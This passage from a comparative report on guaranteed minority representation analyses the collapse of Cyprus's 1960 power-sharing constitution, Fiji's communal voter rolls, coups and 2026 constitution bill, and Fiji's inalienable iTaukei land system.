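Eight of the thirteen proposals would have changed basic articles, which even a unanimous House could not lawfully amend. None of them touched the 35:15 division of the House or the 7:3 division of the cabinet, both of which gave Turkish Cypriots 1.64 times their share of the population. Without separate majorities or the veto, the 35 could outvote the 15 on everything, so Makarios did not need to cut Turkish Cypriot seats, and Turkish Cypriots could see this too. Two of the proposals would have enlarged the role of Turkish Cypriot office-holders when their Greek Cypriot counterparts were away, but this was poor compensation for losing the veto.

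*The Constitution*, an account by the UN peacekeeping force in Cyprus (UNFICYP), reports that Vice-President Küçük did not reply immediately and that the Turkish government promptly and categorically rejected the proposals. Country Studies adds that Küçük had reportedly agreed to consider them. The Turkish Communal Chamber later replied that Greek Cypriots had never tried to apply the constitution in good faith, that the republic rested on two communities, and that it was wrong to call them a majority and a minority.

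Fighting broke out in Nicosia on 21 December. Three days later the 650 Turkish soldiers stationed on the island left their camp and took up positions on the city's northern edge. The three guarantors set up a joint peacekeeping force, although British troops did almost all the patrolling. On 30 December the parties agreed on a neutral zone along a ceasefire line, the "green line". A conference in London in January failed. The UN's observer reported heavy casualties, hostage-taking and the disintegration of the machinery of government, and in March 1964 the Security Council authorised a peacekeeping force.

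Turkish Cypriots left the government during this violence, and the two sides still disagree about why. Greek Cypriots say that the ministers, deputies and officials withdrew, under leaders who were preparing a separate administration. Turkish Cypriots say that armed men drove them out and that the government then kept them out. Papastylianos and Country Studies both say "withdrew", which fits the winter of 1963 better than what followed. In July 1965 Turkish Cypriot deputies asked to return to the House, and its president, Glafcos Clerides, told them that they would first have to accept the changes made in their absence. These included the end of separate majorities, one of the thirteen points. Even if the first departure was voluntary, the Greek Cypriot side set the terms of return from then on. The exit was also not complete, since Turkish Cypriot judges went back to work in 1964 and sat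 until 1966.

### Why it failed so soon

Demographic drift cannot explain a breakdown that came three years and four months after independence. Even if the Turkish Cypriot population had grown two percentage points a year more slowly than the rest, a very large gap, its share would have fallen only from 18.3% to 17.3% over that time. The ratio of its share of House seats to its share of the population would have risen from 1.64 to 1.73. In fact, its population share had barely changed since the 1946 census. The quota was already far from proportional when the leaders signed it.

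That leaves the original surplus as a possible cause. Greek Cypriots resented it, above all in the civil service, where a quota of 30% instead of 18.3% gave Turkish Cypriots about 117 extra jobs in every thousand. The surplus helps explain why Greek Cypriot officials were slow to fill the quota. But it does not explain why the state had no income tax law or town councils, because a Turkish Cypriot group with ten seats, its proportional share, could have blocked both just as easily. Makarios's list also suggests that the seats were not the cause, since it did not include them.

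The vetoes explain more of the paralysis than the extra posts do. They did the most harm because the old tax and municipal laws expired when the two sides could not agree on new ones, so refusing to vote could leave the state with no tax or municipal law. In Lebanon the old electoral rules stay in force when reform fails, which is frustrating but leaves a working law. A similar clause in Cyprus, keeping the old laws in force until the House replaced them, would have weakened the vetoes. But a Turkish Cypriot negotiator had reason to refuse it, because it would also have removed the minority's best means of making the government honour the job quota. In practice the extra posts and the vetoes worked against each other. Only the Greek Cypriots could carry out the promise of extra posts, and when they did not, the Turkish Cypriots could use their vetoes to retaliate.

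Better rules for resolving deadlock might still have failed. The constitution sent disputes over public posts to a court, yet those posts were still the main source of conflict. The court could rule only as long as politicians respected it.

The rival aims of union with Greece (enosis) and partition lay behind all four quarrels. The settlement ruled out both, so many politicians on each side did not share the constitution's central purpose. Country Studies says that the Greek Cypriots' main objection to the agreements was the ban on enosis. A secret Greek Cypriot paper, the Akritas Plan, treated amending the constitution as a step toward ending the guarantee and then choosing union. Turkish Cypriot leaders also drew up plans for a separate administration. Historians dispute how far these plans guided events, but the plans help explain why each side saw a trap in ordinary administrative questions.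 Separate town councils, for example, could be a convenience or a first step toward partition, depending on what the other community intended.

Between 1968 and 1974 Clerides negotiated with the Turkish Cypriot leader Rauf Denktash, whose side was prepared to give up the vice-president's veto and accept about 20% of seats and posts in return for more local self-government. They could not agree on how much self-government, because Greek Cypriots still feared partition. The dispute over the form of the state therefore continued even though the Turkish Cypriot side was willing to give up both the veto and its extra seats and posts. The talks are limited evidence, though, because by then many Turkish Cypriots lived in armed enclaves and were bargaining from a much worse position than in 1960.

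Papastylianos offers a fourth explanation, that the state was small. He argues that small states often leave constitution-making to a few leaders, depend on stronger neighbours, have weak parties and move toward majority rule. In Cyprus, outsiders set the constitution's unamendable articles, an international treaty protected them, and foreign troops backed the treaty, an arrangement he calls "external unamendability". Apart from AKEL, Cyprus had few organised parties through which people could pursue disagreements across communal lines or within a community.

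The point about parties is the most useful because it identifies something that could have been different. Proportional elections on each communal roll might have produced Greek Cypriot deputies who needed Turkish Cypriot votes in the House, though changing the electoral law also required separate majorities. The effect of smallness is harder to test. Distrust between ethnic groups and interference by neighbours are common in large states too, and Cyprus's neighbours mattered because two of them each claimed one of its communities. Papastylianos also writes that three articles, on the army, the municipalities and separate majorities, were never put into practice. This is right for the first two, but Turkish Cypriot deputies used separate majorities to block the income tax law.

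As intended, the guarantors' treaty made it dangerous for Greek Cypriots to abolish the vetoes openly. It also gave Turkey a reason to answer proposals addressed to the Turkish Cypriots, and Turkey did so before the vice-president had replied. Two of the three guarantors were each the kin state of one community, so neither community could regard the guarantors as neutral enforcers of the whole bargain.

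### Governing under a constitution written for two

After 1963 the republic's institutions still required signatures and votes from officeholders who were no longer there. In 1964 the remaining deputies merged the Constitutional Court and the High Court, both of which had lost their foreign presidents, into a new Supreme Court. Turkish Cypriot defendants in a criminal case argued that the merger law was invalid. In *Attorney General v. Ibrahim*, in November 1964, the new court upheld it under the doctrine of necessity, which allows a state to depart from its constitution when obeying it would make government impossible. The judges required that the necessity be imperative and unavoidable, that no other remedy exist, and that the measure be proportionate and temporary.

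The temporary measure is now more than sixty years old. The constitution still provides for a Turkish Cypriot vice-president, separate majorities and a 70:30 House. In 1985 the House raised its membership from 50 to 80 and kept the ratio, reserving 56 seats for Greek Cypriots and 24 for Turkish Cypriots, which have stayed empty. Article 62 requires two-thirds of each community's deputies to approve a change in the number of seats. The Turkish Cypriots had no deputies, so this change also rested on the doctrine of necessity, as have the constitutional amendments the House has passed since 1989. The quota is the most heavily entrenched discussed so far and remains in the constitution, but it protects nobody because enforcing it depended on the protected community's deputies being present to vote.

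Greek Cypriot governments can say that they have kept the other community's places open. Turkish Cypriots reply that the doctrine lets one community run a state that belongs to two. The unchanged rules also harmed a few people more directly. Ibrahim Aziz, a Turkish Cypriot living in the government-controlled part of Nicosia, asked to vote in the 2001 parliamentary election. The authorities refused because the constitution bars Turkish Cypriots from the Greek Cypriot roll, and no Turkish Cypriot roll was in use. The Supreme Court held that it could not fill this gap in the law. In *Aziz v. Cyprus* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Cyprus had violated his right to vote and discriminated against him. A 2006 law now lets Turkish Cypriots who live in the government-controlled area vote and stand in parliamentary elections alongside Greek Cypriots. The law does not use a separate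 Turkish Cypriot roll, and the 24 seats reserved for that community are still empty.

In July 1974 officers backed by the military regime in Athens overthrew Makarios and installed a supporter of enosis. Turkey invaded five days later, citing Article IV. The article allowed Turkey to act alone only to restore the order of 1960, but after a second advance in August it kept more than a third of the island and did not restore the constitution. Well over 150,000 Greek Cypriots fled or were expelled to the south, and tens of thousands of Turkish Cypriots moved north. In 1983 the north declared itself an independent state, which only Turkey recognises.

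Immigration from Turkey has since changed the northern population, and the two sides count it differently. The table uses rounded figures for 2011, when both administrations held censuses, and shows what a 30% share of seats would amount to under each count. The republic's statisticians estimated the number of Turkish Cypriots at about 90,000, while the northern authorities counted about 190,000 of their own citizens and 286,000 residents.

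| Who counts | North or Turkish Cypriot (thousands) | South or Greek Cypriot (thousands) | Northern or Turkish Cypriot share | Ratio with 30% of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The republic's estimate of the two communities | 90 | 680 | 11.7% | 2.57 |
| Northern citizens and Greek Cypriots | 190 | 680 | 21.8% | 1.37 |
| All residents of each side | 286 | 840 | 25.4% | 1.18 |

The surplus has grown since 1960 on the first basis and shrunk on the other two. Greek Cypriots reject the larger counts because they include settlers who arrived after the invasion, and accepting them would reward the invasion. However, many of the settlers' children were born on the island and know no other home. The counts would matter for citizenship and voting in any reunified state, but they have seldom been the main obstacle in the talks.

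### Political equality in the talks

Since 1977 the declared aim of negotiations has been a federation of two communities and, in later formulations, two zones. In 1991 the Security Council endorsed a definition of political equality under which each community must participate effectively in every federal body, though not necessarily in equal numbers. The definition does not specify how many decisions one community should be able to block.

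In April 2004 about 65% of Turkish Cypriots voted for a UN plan named after Secretary-General Kofi Annan, and about 76% of Greek Cypriots voted against it. The next serious attempt collapsed at Crans-Montana in Switzerland in July 2017, with Turkey's troops and the guarantees among the main disputes. Turkish Cypriot negotiators wanted a presidency that rotates between the communities and a rule that cabinet decisions need at least one Turkish Cypriot vote. Nicos Anastasiades, then president of the republic, later objected that applying such a rule to every decision would paralyse the state, and he wanted to restrict it to vital interests. Makarios had made a similar complaint in 1963. Turkish Cypriots still give much the same answer, that a community with three ministers out of ten can lose every vote that lacks such a rule.

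From 2020 the Turkish Cypriot leader Ersin Tatar demanded recognition of two sovereign states. In October 2025 voters in the north replaced him with Tufan Erhürman, who favours a federation and won almost 63% of the vote. Erhürman wants the Greek Cypriot side to accept political equality, including a rotating presidency, before formal negotiations begin. He also wants a timetable and an assurance that Turkish Cypriots will not return to their present isolation if Greek Cypriots walk away again. On 11 December 2025 he and President Nikos Christodoulides met the UN envoy, María Ángela Holguín, and agreed that the aim was a settlement with political equality as the Security Council's resolutions describe it. By the end of that year formal negotiations had not resumed, and the leaders had not settled whether political equality includes a rotating presidency or how often one community's vote can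 block the other.

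## Fiji's separate voter rolls and the coups

In Cyprus the larger community wanted to escape the rules, but the soldiers who first broke Fiji's rules came from the iTaukei, the community those rules protected most. The iTaukei share of the population was rising at the time.

Between 1879 and 1916 the British brought about 60,000 labourers from India to work in Fiji's sugar industry. Most stayed, and by the 1946 census their descendants, the Indo-Fijians, slightly outnumbered the iTaukei. Indo-Fijian politicians had been asking since 1929 for a common roll, a single list on which every vote counts the same. Chiefs and European settlers refused, since a common roll would probably have made the Indo-Fijians the largest bloc of voters. Britain kept communal rolls until Fiji's independence in 1970, and Fiji continued to use them until the 2006 election.

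### The rolls beside the census

The table sets the seats that each constitution reserved for a community beside the population shares in the census closest before it.

| Rules of | iTaukei seats | Indo-Fijian seats | Seats for others | Seats open to anyone | iTaukei share | Indo-Fijian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 42.4% | 50.5% |
| 1970 | 22 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 42.4% | 50.5% |
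| 1990 | 37 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 46.0% | 48.7% |
| 1997 | 23 | 19 | 4 | 25 | 50.8% | 43.7% |
| 2013 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 56.8% | 37.5% |

In 1970 only 27 of the 52 seats had communal rolls: 12 iTaukei, 12 Indo-Fijian and 3 for "general electors", mainly Europeans, people of mixed descent and Chinese. In the other 25, the national seats, the law fixed the candidate's community but voters of every community could vote, much as in India's reserved constituencies. Each voter had four votes, one on their own communal roll and three in national seats.

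The 1990 constitution filled every seat from communal rolls and reserved the post of prime minister for an iTaukei. The 1997 constitution had 46 communal seats and 25 in which people of any ethnicity could stand and vote. The 2013 constitution abolished the communal rolls and made the whole country one constituency, where parties that get at least 5% of the vote win seats in proportion to their votes. The new parliament began with 50 seats and now has 55.

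| Seats and census | iTaukei ratio | Indo-Fijian ratio | Others' ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 seats, 1966 census | 1.00 | 0.84 | 2.18 |
| 1970 seats, 1986 census | 0.92 | 0.87 | 2.95 |
| 1990 seats, 1986 census | 1.15 | 0.79 | 1.64 |
| 1990 seats, 1996 census | 1.04 | 0.88 | 1.56 |
| 1997 communal seats, 1996 census | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.58 |
| 1997 communal seats, 2007 census | 0.88 | 1.10 | 1.53 |

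The 1970 figures are slightly off because Rotumans and other Pacific Islanders voted on the iTaukei roll, while the census counts them separately.

Only the 1990 constitution gave the iTaukei a share of seats clearly larger than their share of the population, and even then the ratio was far below the Turkish Cypriots' 1.64. In 1970 the smallest group's surplus mattered most. The two main communities had 22 seats each, so that group's eight general members held the balance. Most of them sided with the Alliance Party of Ratu Sir Kamisese Mara, a high chief who had led Fiji since before independence. The Alliance could reach 30 of 52 seats without a single Indo-Fijian member.

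This arrangement nearly failed in April 1977. A nationalist party took about a quarter of the votes on the iTaukei roll, which split the Alliance's support, and the mainly Indo-Fijian National Federation Party (NFP) won 26 seats to the Alliance's 24. While the NFP quarrelled over its leadership, the governor-general, himself a high chief, reappointed Mara as prime minister. The Alliance won a new election in September.

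### 1987: the same seats and a different government

Ten years later, in April 1987, the Alliance lost the election outright to a coalition of the NFP and the Fiji Labour Party, which trade unionists had founded in 1985.

| Type of seat | Alliance | NFP and Labour |
|---|---|---|
| iTaukei roll | 12 | 0 |
| Indo-Fijian roll | 0 | 12 |
| General roll | 3 | 0 |
| National seats, iTaukei candidates | 3 | 7 |
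| National seats, Indo-Fijian candidates | 3 | 7 |
| National seats, general candidates | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 28 |

The new parliament had 22 iTaukei, 22 Indo-Fijians and 8 others, like every parliament since independence, so no community had lost a seat. The prime minister, Timoci Bavadra, was an iTaukei doctor. His government could not lawfully have taken iTaukei land, because changes to the land laws needed the consent of senators nominated by the Great Council of Chiefs. But his coalition had won no seats on the iTaukei roll and less than a tenth of its votes. The coalition's seven iTaukei members came from mixed constituencies, where Indo-Fijian votes had helped to elect them.

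Opponents formed the Taukei Movement, which marched and blocked roads. On 14 May Lieutenant Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka, the army's third-ranking officer, led masked soldiers into parliament and arrested the government. The governor-general tried to broker a compromise, and in September Mara and Bavadra agreed to share a caretaker government. Rabuka staged a second coup days later, on 25 September, and declared a republic in October. The second coup led to the 1990 constitution.

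The protected community's supporters broke the rules when the rules produced a government they did not accept. A quota can fix how many members each community has, but those members decide whom they govern with. The iTaukei seats had been safe throughout, but the Alliance's voters could no longer assume that the Alliance would always be in office.

The coup only partly fits the earlier argument about a first strike by the protected group, which assumes that the group expects to grow weaker. The iTaukei had risen from 42.4% to 46.0% of the population in twenty years, so waiting would have strengthened them at the polls. But they might have lost control of the army, which was almost entirely iTaukei, because a new government could have changed its commanders and recruitment.

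Some writers think that ethnic fear was mostly a cover. *Fiji: Shattered Coups* (Robertson and Tamanisau, 1988) emphasizes class instead. Labour had attracted workers from both communities after a wage freeze in 1984, and Bavadra was a commoner from the west of the main island, where many people resented the eastern chiefs who ran the Alliance. Mara joined Rabuka's first council of ministers, which suggests that the defeated chiefs were not bystanders. But the second coup overturned an agreement that Mara had made, and Rabuka, also a commoner, became prime minister in 1992. Chiefly interests therefore explain the first coup better than the second.

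The army had its own interests. It roughly doubled in size after 1987, and its leaders received immunity and, in several cases, government posts. So although breaking the rules badly harmed the country, the people who did it faced almost no consequences. None of these motives rules out the others. Fear of losing iTaukei control still best explains why the soldiers obeyed and so many civilians approved, since ordinary iTaukei had little to gain from restoring the Alliance's ministers.

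### The case against communal rolls and the case for them

The 1990 constitution required its own review within seven years. Rabuka's government appointed a commission under Sir Paul Reeves, a former governor-general of New Zealand, with one iTaukei member, Tomasi Vakatora, and one Indo-Fijian member, the historian Brij Lal. In its 1996 report, *Towards a United Future*, the commission argued that communal rolls had turned parties into ethnic organisations. Each election became a contest over which community would govern, and the losing community could see its defeat as permanent. The commission thought special legal protection for land and custom would serve iTaukei interests better than control of the cabinet.

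The commission wanted Fiji to move away from communal seats gradually but firmly. It proposed a house of 70 with 45 open seats and, as a transitional measure, 25 reserved seats. It also recommended the alternative vote, the ranked ballot that Horowitz favours, and wanted constituencies mixed enough that candidates would need second preferences from other communities.

The commission wanted 64% of the seats to be open, but the 1997 constitution left 35% open. Every member of parliament who voted on the constitution held a seat from a communal roll. Parliament kept the commission's proposal for the alternative vote and added a right for any party with at least a tenth of the seats to join the cabinet.

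Defenders of the rolls had a serious argument. In mixed constituencies, a community may be nominally represented by people most of its own voters rejected, as the 1987 results illustrate. A separate roll lets a community choose who speaks for it, which matters to a people with its own language, chiefs and land. Many iTaukei also saw the rolls as recognition that they were the country's first people. The commission's 25 reserved seats would have met part of this concern, but a community with 12 of those seats in a house of 70 would have had to rely mostly on the open seats.

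The first election under the new rules, in 1999, went badly for the parties that had negotiated them. Labour won 37 of the 71 seats with about 32% of first preferences. The NFP, whose leader had worked with Rabuka on the constitution, won about a third of the votes on the Indo-Fijian roll but no seats. Rabuka's party won eight. Voters could tick a party's box and accept its ranking of the other candidates, and more than nine in ten did, so party officials decided where most preferences went. Several iTaukei parties ranked Labour above Rabuka's party because they wanted him out of office.

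Jon Fraenkel, a political scientist, and Bernard Grofman, an expert on voting systems, took this as evidence that the alternative vote does not reliably reward moderates. Horowitz replied that politicians had gutted the plan before anyone tried it. He has a point, because in 46 of the 71 seats candidates had no voters from other communities to appeal to. But in the other 25, parties exchanged preferences across communal lines to punish the two parties that had compromised.

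By 2006 voters had divided almost completely along ethnic lines. The main iTaukei party won all 23 seats on the iTaukei roll, and Labour won all 19 on the Indo-Fijian roll. The commission's fear about communal rolls looks justified, although a violent coup had happened in the meantime and would have pushed voters apart under any electoral system.

### 2000 and 2006

Labour's leader, Mahendra Chaudhry, became Fiji's first Indo-Fijian prime minister in 1999. Unlike Bavadra's coalition, his government had strong support from the iTaukei roll, since the iTaukei parties that joined it held most of the roll's 23 seats. On 19 May 2000 George Speight, a businessman, and soldiers from an elite army unit took Chaudhry and his ministers hostage in parliament, and held Chaudhry for 56 days. Speight demanded iTaukei control of the government and an end to the 1997 constitution.

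Crowds came to the parliament grounds because they feared an Indo-Fijian prime minister, but that fear does not explain who led the coup or whom its leaders attacked. Speight had lost his post as chairman of the state timber company and was facing criminal charges. He also demanded that Mara, by then president, leave office. Many of Speight's supporters came from Tailevu and neighbouring provinces, whose chiefs had long competed with Mara's allies in the east. The coup ended Mara's career as well as Chaudhry's, so rivalry among the iTaukei seems at least as important as rivalry between iTaukei and Indo-Fijians.

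The army commander, Frank Bainimarama, declared martial law, had Speight arrested after the hostages were freed, and installed Laisenia Qarase, an iTaukei banker, as prime minister. In 2001 the Court of Appeal ruled that the 1997 constitution was still in force, and Qarase won an election under it.

In the coup of 5 December 2006, one iTaukei leader, Bainimarama, overthrew another, Qarase, so it does not fit a pattern of one community against another. Qarase had won again in May with about four-fifths of iTaukei votes, and his cabinet included Labour ministers, the first real use of the 1997 power-sharing clause. The two men had quarrelled over a bill that could have given amnesty to people involved in the 2000 coup. Mutinous soldiers linked to that coup had tried to kill Bainimarama in November 2000. The government had also tried to replace him, and the police were investigating him.

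Bainimarama said he took power to end corruption and racial politics. He later abolished the communal rolls, which supports his claim about racial politics, but the timing of the coup fits his personal and institutional interests more closely.

| Break | What set it off | Who acted | Effect on the rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 1987 | A government with no member from the iTaukei roll | Rabuka and the army | The 1970 rules lapsed |
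| 25 September 1987 | An agreement to share a caretaker government | Rabuka and the army | The 1990 constitution made every seat communal |
| 19 May 2000 | Protests against the first Indo-Fijian prime minister | Speight and some soldiers | A court kept the 1997 rules in force |
| 5 December 2006 | A dispute between the government and the army commander | Bainimarama and the army | The 2013 constitution abolished the rolls |

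The second column does not list population change, and at the first two breaks the seat quotas were within about a tenth of the iTaukei share. The common factor is that a small, armed and almost entirely iTaukei group could remove a government and expect to escape punishment.

### How the coups changed the population

The coups changed Fiji's population much more than earlier population change had affected the voter rolls. The drift formula at the start of this report gives the difference between the two communities' growth rates from one census to the next.

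| Period | iTaukei growth minus Indo-Fijian growth, percentage points a year | iTaukei per 100 Indo-Fijians at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1976 | 0.6 | 89 |
| 1976–1986 | 0.6 | 94 |
| 1986–1996 | 2.1 | 116 |
| 1996–2007 | 2.4 | 152 |

Before the coups, the iTaukei were slowly catching up with the Indo-Fijians in number, mainly because Indo-Fijian families were having fewer children. At that pace, the two groups would have been equal in size in about 1996, and the iTaukei would have become a majority of the whole population in about 2014. But they were already a majority in the 1996 census.

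Emigration accounts for most of the change. Official figures show roughly 5,000 people a year leaving after 1987, about twice as many as before, and around nine in ten were Indo-Fijian. Many were teachers, doctors and accountants who could get visas for Australia, New Zealand or North America. If the Indo-Fijian population had kept growing at its 1976–1986 rate, it would have reached about 415,000 in 1996, but the census found 339,000. Falling birth rates must explain some of the 76,000 shortfall. From the late 1990s, the expiry of farm leases on iTaukei land, which its owners cannot sell, also pushed Indo-Fijian families out of the cane districts.

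The Indo-Fijians' reserved seats, 27 under the 1990 constitution and 19 under the 1997 one, did not protect them from soldiers, and those who could leave often did. The 1997 rolls initially gave both main communities a share of the reserved seats close to their share of the population. Over the next ten years, emigration reduced the Indo-Fijian share of the population, but the fixed allocation kept their share of reserved seats from falling and the iTaukei share from rising.

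This also changed who had a reason to want communal seats. Bainimarama's government never published ethnic figures from the 2017 census, so current shares are estimates. The Fijian economist Wadan Narsey puts the iTaukei at about 67% of the population. If other groups are still about 6%, his estimate implies that the growth gap has stayed near 2.5 points a year since 2007, which is plausible given the earlier figures. At 67%, the iTaukei share of the 1997 communal seats would be only 0.75 times their share of the population. iTaukei politicians would therefore probably win fewer seats under the old rolls than in open elections.

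### The 2026 Bill

Rabuka returned as prime minister in December 2022, 35 years after his coups, leading a coalition that included the NFP. He had promised to amend the 2013 constitution. Amending it required the support of three-quarters of parliament and three-quarters of registered voters, and a bill to do so failed in March 2025 with 40 votes for and 14 against (RNZ, 2025). The government then asked the Supreme Court for an opinion, arguing that the rules effectively prohibited any amendment, according to the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA. The court's opinion lowered the requirement to two-thirds of parliament and a simple majority in a referendum (Chand and Narayan, 2025, *Govt happy constitution amendment will require support of 2/3 of parliament*).

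A Constitution Review Commission held meetings around the country for six months and reported to parliament. The government tabled Bill No. 32 on 30 September 2026.

The proposed House of Representatives would have no seats reserved for any community. According to fijivillage's *2026 Constitution Amendment Bill Tabled in Parliament*, 33 of the 55 members would represent constituencies and 22 would come from party lists. Voters would elect each constituency member by simple plurality, and the total votes for a party's candidates would determine its share of the whole House. A party that won 40% of the vote and 15 constituencies would be entitled to 22 seats, so it would get seven from its list. A party would need 5% of the vote to qualify.

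The lists cannot always restore proportionality. If one party took all 33 constituencies with half of the vote, it would have 60% of a 55-seat House. An Indo-Fijian party should clear the 5% threshold if it could unite even a fifth of that community. A party of the old general electors would find it nearly impossible to clear, because people outside the two main communities were 5.7% of the population in 2007 and almost all of them would have to vote for it.

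The five maritime constituencies (Rotuma, Yasawa, Kadavu, Lomaiviti and Lau) are the closest thing to communal seats in the House. Their residents are overwhelmingly iTaukei or, on Rotuma, Rotuman. All except Yasawa match census areas, and those four had 4.7% of the population in 2007 but would have 12% of the constituencies. The seats are still defined by residence, so an Indo-Fijian living in Lau could vote and stand there. The islands would gain members, but the parties strong there would gain little overall, because a party that wins an island seat normally gets one fewer from its list.

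The Bill would also bring back a Senate, which Fiji has not had since the 2006 coup. An upper house can contain community seats even if the lower house has none. The Great Council of Chiefs nominated 8 of the 22 senators under the 1970 constitution and 14 of the 32 under the 1997 one. Bainimarama abolished the council in 2012, and Rabuka's government has since restored it. Fiji Sun's *Unity Fiji warns rushed Constitution risks repeating past mistakes* (2026) reported that Unity Fiji, a small party, told the parliamentary committee on the Bill that it supports a Senate but wants its members elected on merit. The committee can still propose changes to how senators are chosen before the final vote.

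Some recognition of the iTaukei now comes through symbols instead of reserved seats. Fijivillage reports that the Bill keeps "Fijians" as the name for all citizens, allows a separate name for the indigenous people, and lists Christian values among the foundations of a state that is otherwise separate from religion. Most Indo-Fijians are Hindu or Muslim, so they may care more about the reference to Christian values than about the electoral system.

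Communal voting has continued since the communal rolls were abolished. Fiji Sun's *‘Stop re-electing coup leaders’* (2026) quotes Nitish Sharma, a youth representative, who said that many iTaukei back Rabuka and many Indo-Fijians back Bainimarama, and urged both groups to drop coup leaders. This is one observer's impression, but if he is right, many Indo-Fijians support the man who abolished the reserved seats that were once their main guarantee of representation.

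The Bill passed its second reading on 2 October by 38 votes to 5, with nine abstentions. Before the vote, *36 votes needed for Constitution Bill* (Naimatau, 2026) reported that the government needed 36 votes in the 53-member House. According to *Fiji's first referendum* (Devpolicy Blog, 2026), the Speaker required two-thirds of the 52 members present, or 35 votes, although parliament's standing orders refer to all members. The Speaker's rule makes the Bill easier to pass when opponents walk out.

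By early November both of Rabuka's coalition partners, the NFP and the Social Democratic Liberal Party (SODELPA), opposed the Bill in its current form. Fiji Sun's *Party loyalty and political futures weigh on MPs ahead of Bill vote* (2026) named five ministers and assistant ministers from the two parties whose votes could decide the outcome. If those five and the NFP leader, Biman Prasad, were all among the 38 and nobody else changed sides, losing all six would leave the Bill with 32 votes. That would be too few if the six voted against it, because the Bill would need 35. It would be enough if they walked out, because the threshold would fall to 31 of the remaining 46 members.

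The NFP supports constitutional reform, but told the committee that it should continue after the election through a more inclusive process. It compared the haste with the way Fiji got its 2013 constitution (Fiji Sun, *NFP wants constitutional reform delayed until after election*, 2026). The comparison is fair, because Fijians have never voted on any of their four constitutions, as Devpolicy Blog points out. Prasad said that he would return to the cabinet only if the government deferred the Bill. Rabuka refused on 17 November, saying that he had promised the change to voters (Fiji Sun, *PM firm on proposed Constitution Bill despite NFP opposition*, 2026).

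A separate military bill would require cabinet approval before soldiers could carry weapons in support of the police. Fiji Sun's *Proposed RFMF Bill aims to make military coups more difficult* (2026) reports on a public consultation about the bill. An army officer, Major Jone Lesivakarua, said there that the proposed constitution would also limit the military to responding to external threats and assisting civilian authorities. A naval officer, Atunaisa Waqainabete, said that legislation alone "cannot stop a coup". Fiji's history supports his view, since it had four coups in twenty years and each was illegal when it happened.

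The committee's original deadline was 2 November, but it asked for more time. On 26 November Rabuka said that parliament would take up Bill 32 in its sitting of 14 to 18 December (fijivillage's *Constitution Bill to be tabled in another parliament sitting* (2026)). The writs for the general election must be issued by 24 December and the vote held by 6 February 2027, possibly on the same day as the referendum. Rabuka said that if the Bill fails, it will die with the current parliament. If it passes, committee member Sachida Nand says the new constitution would take effect only in September 2027 (Fiji Sun's *Constitution review not linked to election, committee insists* (2026)). Either way, Fijians will vote in the coming election under the 2013 rules, with a single national roll and no seats reserved for any community.

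## Fiji's land that cannot be sold

Fiji abolished its communal rolls, but an older guarantee to the iTaukei is still in force. Most of the country's land belongs to iTaukei clans, who may not sell it to anyone except the state. Other Fijians can use that land only as tenants.

### From cession to the trust board

When the leading chiefs ceded Fiji to Britain in 1874, settlers had already bought or claimed some of the best land. The colonial government upheld only the titles it thought settlers had properly acquired with the owners' agreement, according to *Protected Rights of Communities and Groups*, a chapter of the Reeves commission's 1996 report. The first resident governor, Sir Arthur Gordon, stopped further sales. A later governor allowed them again from 1905, and about 100,000 acres, some 2% of the country, were sold before the practice ended a few years later.

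A Native Lands Commission then recorded the boundaries and owners of the remaining land, and registered most of it to the mataqali, the landowning clan. Cottrell and Ghai write in *Between Coups* that British policy reinforced communal landholding, "verging on the creation" of it. The Reeves commission held that the title comes from custom and that the law only recognises it. These views are compatible, because clans held land long before 1874 but the government chose which kind of group to register.

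In 1940 the government put all this land under a Native Land Trust Board, now the iTaukei Land Trust Board. Since then only the board has been able to grant leases, and the owners cannot mortgage the land.

The Reeves commission put iTaukei land at about 83% of the country, while Cottrell and Ghai put freehold at about 8%, mostly held by Europeans and people of part-European descent. The iTaukei share has since risen to about 87%, mainly because the state gave back land that it had taken over from extinct clans or that nobody had claimed in time. The table shows the share of land divided by the share of population, as for seats, with the 1966 land share assumed to be 83% as well.

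| Census | iTaukei share of land | iTaukei share of population | Ratio | Hectares per iTaukei person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 83% | 42.4% | 1.96 | 7.5 |
| 1996 | 83% | 50.8% | 1.63 | 3.8 |
| 2007 | 87% | 56.8% | 1.53 | 3.3 |

The ratio has moved towards 1 because the protected community grew, unlike in Lebanon, where a shrinking Christian share moved it away from 1. If the protected community is now 67% of the population, as Narsey estimates, the ratio is about 1.3. But land per person has more than halved since 1966, and much of the land is too steep to farm, so a clan may need fields that its members' grandparents were content to lease out.

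### A lease from both sides

The board may set land aside as a reserve, which only iTaukei can lease. It may lease other land to anyone, provided the owners are not using it and are unlikely to need it before the lease ends. When the Reeves commission reported, the board did not have to get the owners' consent or even consult them.

It could keep up to 25% of the rent, which did not cover its costs, so the government paid the shortfall. The rest of the rent went to the clan by rank: 5% to the highest chief, 10% to the head of the wider group of clans, 15% to the head of the mataqali and 70% to its other members. For a farm that paid F$1,000 a year and a clan with 100 ordinary members, the rent would be divided as follows.

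| Recipient | Amount from a rent of F$1,000 |
|---|---|
| Trust board | F$250.00 |
| Highest chief | F$37.50 |
| Head of the wider group | F$75.00 |
| Head of the mataqali | F$112.50 |
| Each of 100 other members | F$5.25 |

Cottrell and Ghai conclude that most members gained very little from the land and that the system strengthened the chiefs. They add that some commentators think the resentment directed at cane farmers should be directed at the clan and land system. Defenders of the old shares replied that chiefs had to pay for ceremonies and help members in need. Since 2011 all living members of a clan have received equal shares. In the example, if the board kept 10%, each of the 103 people would get F$8.74. Equal shares are fairer, but each payment is still tiny because so many people own one small farm.

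Most cane farmers were Indo-Fijians, who could seldom buy land because so little of it was freehold. Their main protection was the Agricultural Landlord and Tenant Act, which provided for terms of ten or thirty years, with a right to one extension of twenty years. It also provided for periodic reviews of the rent, which could not exceed 6% of the land's unimproved value. At the end of the lease, the landlord had to compensate the tenant only for improvements the landlord had agreed to. A ten-year lease that began in 1967 and was extended therefore expired in 1997.

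### When the leases ran out

About 13,000 farm leases on iTaukei land were due to expire over the three decades from 1997, including about 3,500 in 1999 and 2000. The board renewed some leases for the sitting tenants and gave other farms to members of the clan that owned the land. Some land went out of cultivation.

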